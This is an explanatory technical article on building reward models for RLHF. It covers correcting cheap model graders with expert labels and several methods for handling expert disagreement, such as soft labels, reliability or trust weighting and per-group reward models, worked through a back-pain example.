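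The correction is worthwhile only if the grader's scores are close enough to the experts'. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) showed that, when the grader is much cheaper than the experts, the average squared difference between their scores must be smaller than the variance of the experts' scores. When every verdict is a win (1) or a loss (0), the average squared difference is the share of pairs on which they disagree, and the variance is at most 0.25. A grader that only names winners must therefore agree with the experts on more than 75% of pairs, even when the variance is at its maximum. At 66% agreement with no ties, a developer would do better to use the experts alone.

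A grader can meet the limit more easily if it reports probabilities. If it assigns a probability of 66% to its preferred answer each time and is right 66% of the time, its average squared error is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. This is just below the limit, so the grader would help a little.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also calculated the best share of pairs to send to experts:

share = √(grader's cost ÷ expert's cost × squared error ÷ (variance − squared error))

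The table applies their formulas to a grader that picks winners and costs 1% as much as an expert, assuming A and B are evenly matched. The last column shows the total cost of reaching a given precision, relative to using experts alone.

| Grader's agreement with experts | Share of pairs to send to experts | Cost compared with experts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | All | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% |
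| 90% | 8% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 29% |

A fairly good grader saves very little. The savings become large only when the grader agrees with experts about 90% of the time, and at that point the experts mainly check that it still agrees with them.

The developer can also send the experts a larger share of the hard pairs without distorting the estimate, provided that every pair has some chance of selection and the developer divides each correction by that chance. If hard pairs have a 40% chance and easy pairs a 10% chance, a correction on a hard pair counts 2.5 times and one on an easy pair counts ten times. Rechecking only disagreements distorts the estimate because the other pairs have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for that.

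In one of the paper's tests, which compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, selecting pairs in this way reached a typical error of 5 percentage points for about 40% of the usual cost. The test replaced human experts' verdicts with the majority of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap grader was a smaller Google model trained to predict those judgements, so the two probably agreed more than a model and a lawyer would. Another test used human verdicts on whether answers were correct and backed by their source. The correction saved money there too, but favouring the harder items was only slightly better than choosing items at random, because the grader's estimates of its own uncertainty were too poor to show where it was likely to be wrong.

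A developer also has to know the grader's error before using the formulas. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar data to learn from, they first had the stronger rater judge 200 items. Those judgements still count towards the final estimate, but they would take up two-fifths of a budget of 500 judgements.

The method estimates averages and doesn't correct individual labels. A developer may learn that the grader favours A by five points without learning which of its 10,000 verdicts are wrong, and a reward model trained on those verdicts would still learn the grader's bias. The double-judged pairs can suggest where the mistakes are, for example among longer answers, and the developer can then change the grader's instructions or send more pairs of that kind to the lawyers. But if only 30 of the sampled pairs involve long answers, the win rate estimated from the lawyers' verdicts could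 be off by 18 points in either direction. The developer would be wise to confirm the pattern on new pairs before changing anything.

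## How should a reward model use experts who disagree?

Senior experts sometimes disagree even after checking the facts. The developer then has to combine their verdicts into one training signal. The usual method, a majority vote, hides the disagreement. Newer methods preserve it but may also preserve some experts' mistakes. The best method depends largely on why the developer asked the experts.

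### Five treatments of a six-to-four vote

Suppose a 60-year-old woman asks a chatbot about back pain that began two weeks ago. It could give a cautious answer, that she should see a doctor this week, or a direct one, that she should keep moving, take a painkiller and see a doctor only if certain warning signs appear. Of ten clinicians who compare the two, six prefer the cautious answer and four the direct one.

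| Treatment | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| Majority label | The cautious answer is better, just as if all ten had chosen it |
| Soft label of 0.6 | The cautious answer is slightly ahead |
| Dropping the pair | Nothing from this pair |
| Separate scores for each school of thought | One school prefers the cautious answer, the other the direct one |
| Asking for more context | The better answer depends on a missing fact |

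With a majority label, the loss is −ln P, where P is the reward model's probability that a clinician prefers the cautious answer. This loss keeps falling as the cautious answer's lead grows, so only the other training pairs and the length of training limit the lead. A soft label uses the share of votes instead:

loss = −0.6 × ln P − 0.4 × ln(1 − P)

This loss is lowest when P is 60%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 points. Training on ten separate labels would lead to the same difference. When the two answers have equal scores, the majority label pushes the scores apart five times as hard as the soft label does.

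If the developer drops a pair of answers that experts disagree on, the reward model still has to score similar answers, and it may strongly favour one of them because of what it learned from other data. Separate scores keep both views, but the developer still has to choose between them.

More context can remove the need to choose. The clinicians may have made different assumptions about whether the woman has ever had cancer, and a history of cancer would make her back pain more worrying. Suppose the prompt states her history, and nine in ten clinicians prefer the cautious answer if she has had cancer, while nine in ten prefer the direct answer if she hasn't. The developer then has two pairs with leads of 2.2 points in opposite directions, and the model can learn far more from them than from one pair with a lead of 0.41.

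Ten votes are also a small sample. If six of ten clinicians prefer the cautious answer, the share among all similar clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Most developers will have fewer than ten votes, since ten would cost $860 at GDPval's estimate. If the true share is 60%, a panel of three will hide the disagreement 28% of the time by voting unanimously.

### Training on pairs that raters agree about

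Many developers drop pairs that annotators disagree on or discard dissenting votes, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early test of this kind of filtering in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They drew four sets of 2,000 pairs from an existing collection of human choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, and trained a reward model on each set. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was random.

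The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
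|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a spread of agreement levels did best on coherence and relevance but poorly on consistency with the source, the quality closest to factual accuracy. A developer working on medical summaries might therefore prefer the high-agreement set, but the mix of agreement levels may not explain the poor result. The random set had a similar mix, and its correlation on consistency was almost twice as high. With only one reward model per set, much of the difference may be due to chance.

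The poor result for low-agreement pairs is less surprising, because votes on some of those pairs split 11 to 11, and a label on such a pair doesn't show which summary is better. The study gives developers a reason not to train only on easy pairs, but it doesn't support seeking out disagreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers could generate the easy pairs automatically and save people's time for subtler ones.

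Later work has tried to use the votes instead of filtering by them, with mixed results. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested average votes as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss and found them hard to use effectively. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared soft labels with cycling through the individual votes, one per pass through the data. Cycling worked better when each item had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available. The experiments used photographs rather than preference pairs, but the method is easy to try on a panel of three experts.

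### Why raters split

Gooding and Mansoor explained low agreement mainly by how close two summaries were in quality. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for other causes, using the individual votes behind two public datasets of general requests. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understated how often raters diverged.

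The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous requests were a factor in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits reflect individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers interpreted the disagreements, because the raters hadn't explained their votes. A researcher who misses a subtle error may attribute a disagreement to length. The raters also weren't professionals judging work in their own field, and a panel of pharmacists might disagree more often about errors and less often about formatting.

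The study's finding about reward models depends less on these interpretations. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5 gave the two responses in a pair scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. A policy trained on those scores would get nearly as much reward for taking one side of a dispute between raters as for avoiding a fault they agree on.

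### Predicting a range of rewards

A single score can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the experts love and half reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict two numbers for each response, the average reward μ and the spread σ. In the simplest version of this model, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

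Φ converts a distance on the normal bell curve into a probability. A wide spread in either response pulls the prediction towards 50%, even if the averages are far apart.

The table compares this model with ordinary ones. Detection is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without such a split, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Dataset | Accuracy on preferences | Detection of split pairs |
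|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Average and spread | MultiPref | 66.4% | 0.62 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Average and spread | HelpSteer2 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Full distribution over ratings of 1 to 5 | HelpSteer2 | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting the spread didn't reduce accuracy and helped somewhat to detect disagreement. But a detection score of 0.65 is too low for a developer to rely on the model to find disputed answers. Training the Bradley–Terry model on every vote instead of the majority vote didn't help, with detection scores of 0.44 and 0.49.

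Preference pairs reveal the spread only indirectly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale with two yes-or-no labels per response, for whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. If z₁ and z₂ are the positions on the bell curve that match the shares of raters who say yes, then:

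σ = (high bar − low bar) ÷ (z₁ − z₂)

μ = low bar + σ × z₁

In the back-pain example, suppose the bars are 4 and 7 out of 10. If 95% of clinicians rate the cautious answer above 4 and 40% rate it above 7, its average is 6.6 and its spread is 1.6. If 65% rate the direct answer above 4 and 35% rate it above 7, its average is 5.5 and its spread is 3.9. The formula then gives a 60% chance that a clinician prefers the cautious answer, which matches the vote. The ratings also show that 35% of clinicians find the direct answer unacceptable, while only 5% object to the cautious one.

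Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets of split preferences, but the two extra labels came from other reward models or from model graders. A developer with a panel of experts could collect both labels directly by asking the experts whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good enough to send.

The bell curve simplifies disagreement because it has only one peak. If six clinicians rate an answer 3 and four rate it 9, the average is 5.4, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a model that can predict several peaks. Human ratings in HelpSteer2 often formed clusters or opposing groups, and the model predicted several peaks more often when raters disagreed more.

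### Trust, ignore or reverse

Predicting a distribution treats every vote as a valid opinion. Reliability weighting instead assumes that some raters are wrong and tries to work out which. *RE-PO* (2025) gives each rater a reliability η, the chance that their label matches a true preference:

P(rater picks A) = η × P(A is better) + (1 − η) × P(B is better)

The algorithm estimates the probability that each label is correct, trains the reward model on that estimate as a soft label, and sets each rater's reliability to the average estimate across their labels. Suppose the reward model gives the cautious answer an 80% chance of being better, and a clinician with a reliability of 0.9 picks the direct one. Her label then has a 69% chance of being correct. If the model were 98% sure of the cautious answer, the same label would have only a 16% chance. So this method, too, reduces the influence of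 an expert who keeps catching a fault that the model misses.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) also estimate each rater's habits, such as calling too many ties. They then give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree, and report better results than standard methods. But their formula never gives a pair less than half the weight of a unanimous one. Every pair they keep still trains the model to favor one response over the other, although they say the true preference they infer is not meant to force a single correct answer.

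Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and allow negative trust. Their method learns one set of rewards R and a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (R(A) − R(B))))

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, an expert with a trust score α of 1 picks A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 picks at random, and one with α = −1 picks A 12% of the time. Training raises α for experts whose choices fit the current rewards and lowers it for those whose choices contradict them. Experts with negative α still contribute, because the method counts each of their choices as a preference for the other option. The experts don't have to judge the same pairs, which would save money when they are senior professionals.

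The equation has a blind spot. Reversing all the rewards and all the trust values leaves every prediction the same, so the choices alone can't show which side is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with zero rewards and equal trust, which lets the larger side set the direction. They ran 200 simulations with each of these panels:

| Simulated experts | Runs that learned the right direction |
|---|---|
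| Three reliable, one random | 100% |
| Three reliable, one always reversed | 100% |
| One reliable, three always reversed | 0% |

When the rewards started at large random values instead, the first two figures fell to 18% and 36%. In a simulated robot task with three reliable experts and one whose labels were reversed, the full method succeeded about 85% of the time. A competing method that filters out suspicious labels succeeded roughly half as often, and a method that treated all experts as equally reliable learned almost nothing.

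All the experts in these experiments were simulated, and the reversed ones were built to contradict the true reward, which makes them very different from real clinicians who disagree. If the four clinicians who prefer the direct answer do so consistently, and the training data contains mostly choices like this one, the method could give them negative trust. It would then count their votes as support for the cautious answer, turning a six-to-four split into ten to zero. If the data covered a wider range of questions, the four would usually agree with their colleagues and keep positive trust, but a single trust value per expert can't show that they differ on this subject.

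Reversing labels makes most sense for technical mistakes, such as a rater who thinks 1 is the best score on the scale. It would be wise to ask an expert with negative trust what happened before reversing their labels.

Some simpler kinds of weighting may not help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten outside signs of a comparison's reliability, such as the rater's English proficiency or fatigue, on six preference datasets. Even the best sign made no meaningful difference to predictions on four datasets and made them worse on the other two. These tests weighted individual comparisons rather than learning a trust value for each expert, so they don't refute the newer methods, but they suggest that success with simulated raters may not carry over to real ones.

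### One model for each school of thought

If the four clinicians belong to a different school of thought, the developer can train a separate reward model for each school, but first has to find out which experts belong to which. Chhan and colleagues simulated 150 people judging a robot's movements, of whom 110 wanted it to run forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. The pattern of votes was enough to separate the groups, and each group's combined labels were at least 99% correct.

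After more training, the robot could run and jump well at the same time. The two groups then preferred the same movements, and the method no longer found a split. Similarly, an answer about the back pain that lists the reasons to see a doctor this week, then explains what to do if none of them applies, might satisfy both schools.

Separate scores let the developer look for such an answer. Suppose the cautious answer gets 9 from the school with six clinicians and 5 from the school with four, while the combined answer gets 7 from both. An average weighted by the number of clinicians favours the cautious answer, 7.4 to 7. A rule that compares answers by the score from their least satisfied group, which Chhan and colleagues attribute to earlier work, favours the combined answer, 7 to 5.

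Training a separate model for each school takes more data. If 500 senior verdicts are split 300 to 200 between two schools, the typical error in the smaller school's scores will be about 1.6 times what it would be with all 500. Chhan and colleagues' method also requires everyone to judge every pair, which is rarely affordable with experts. When a school has only one member, as among the three psychiatrists, its view can't be distinguished from that person's habits.

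### Policy, fact or authority

Statistics can't settle which of these methods to use. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a review of voting methods for AI, notes that the right rule depends on what one assumes about the raters' errors. That assumption depends in turn on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- As an extension of the designers, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
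- As evidence, raters help the designers find out something, either a fact or what a community prefers.
- As an authority, raters have a right to decide what the model should do, whether or not the designers agree.

The table applies these roles to the back-pain vote, with evidence split into its two kinds.

| Role | Question | Whom to ask | What to do with six to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits our policy? | People who apply the policy well | Decide the case and clarify the policy |
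| Evidence about a fact | Which answer is less likely to lead to harm? | Clinicians with the relevant expertise | Weight votes by accuracy and look for proof |
| Evidence about opinion | Which answer do clinicians prefer? | A representative sample of clinicians | Record the 60% |
| Authority | Which answer should the model give? | A representative sample of the public | Apply the agreed voting rule and accept the result |

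The right label for the same votes depends on what they are used to estimate. If six of ten clinicians choose the cautious answer, a soft label of 0.6 describes clinicians' opinion. As the probability that the cautious answer is factually correct, 0.6 can be too low or too high. If each clinician is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the cautious answer has an 84% chance of being correct. If two of the four dissenters are specialists who are right 95% of the time, the weighted vote favours the direct answer, 7.6 to 5.1.

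Quality checks should also match the raters' role. Coyne classes InstructGPT's contractors as an extension of its designers, because OpenAI preferred contractors who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. That is a reasonable test of whether people can apply a policy, but it would defeat the purpose of asking for independent evidence or a binding decision, because it removes the people most likely to disagree. High agreement among raters is a good sign when they judge a fact, but not when they represent a divided public.

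Coyne counts the correctness of a drug dose as a question of fact, but many professional disputes are harder to classify. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Whether a patient should accept a small risk to avoid a needless appointment depends partly on the patient's values, and medical training gives clinicians no special right to decide it. On Coyne's account, raters gain authority by representing the population, and ten hired clinicians do not represent it. A professional body that already sets standards for its members might have a better claim to authority, at least on matters of professional conduct.

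Coyne recommends separating the questions and collecting feedback on each with a suitable method. In the back pain example, clinicians would judge how likely each answer is to miss a serious illness, and the developer or a representative panel would decide how much risk is acceptable. The drawback is that someone must then decide how much each score counts. Coyne acknowledges this problem but replies that a single overall preference also contains such a decision implicitly.

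### One answer from divided experts

The case for preserving disagreement is strongest when both sides are defensible. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters disagree systematically, the full set of votes describes their judgement much better than any single vote. If four competent clinicians are outvoted, training the reward model on the majority label treats their judgement as an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) questions what a majority label measures when several responses are acceptable.

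But a soft label also preserves experts' mistakes. Suppose the four clinicians had overlooked a drug interaction that made the direct answer dangerous. The soft label would train the reward model to score the safe answer only 0.41 points higher. A majority label would be better in this case, but worse if the six had made the mistake.

Nor does a soft label ensure that the finished model reflects both views. In the RLHF objective described at the start, training balances the score against a penalty for drift, with strength β. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the policy that best meets this objective gives them in the ratio:

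cautious answers ÷ direct answers = e^(score gap ÷ β)

With a reward gap of 0.41 and β = 1, the model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the minority view almost disappears. Even the 60% split isn't obviously desirable, because two patients with the same symptoms could get different advice by chance.

Training the model to ask about the missing fact, or to explain when each approach is suitable, is often a better way to respect both views. Developers who use model graders need to check that the graders don't penalise either response. Zhang and colleagues found that, when a request was ambiguous, a grader gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations. A patient with back pain usually needs to know which possibility applies to her, although covering them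 all may suit a curious reader.

Whichever method they choose, developers should store each expert's vote, anonymous identifier and reason, because they can't recover this information from a majority label. If a later biopsy or court ruling shows that the minority was right, they will also know which experts to consult next time.
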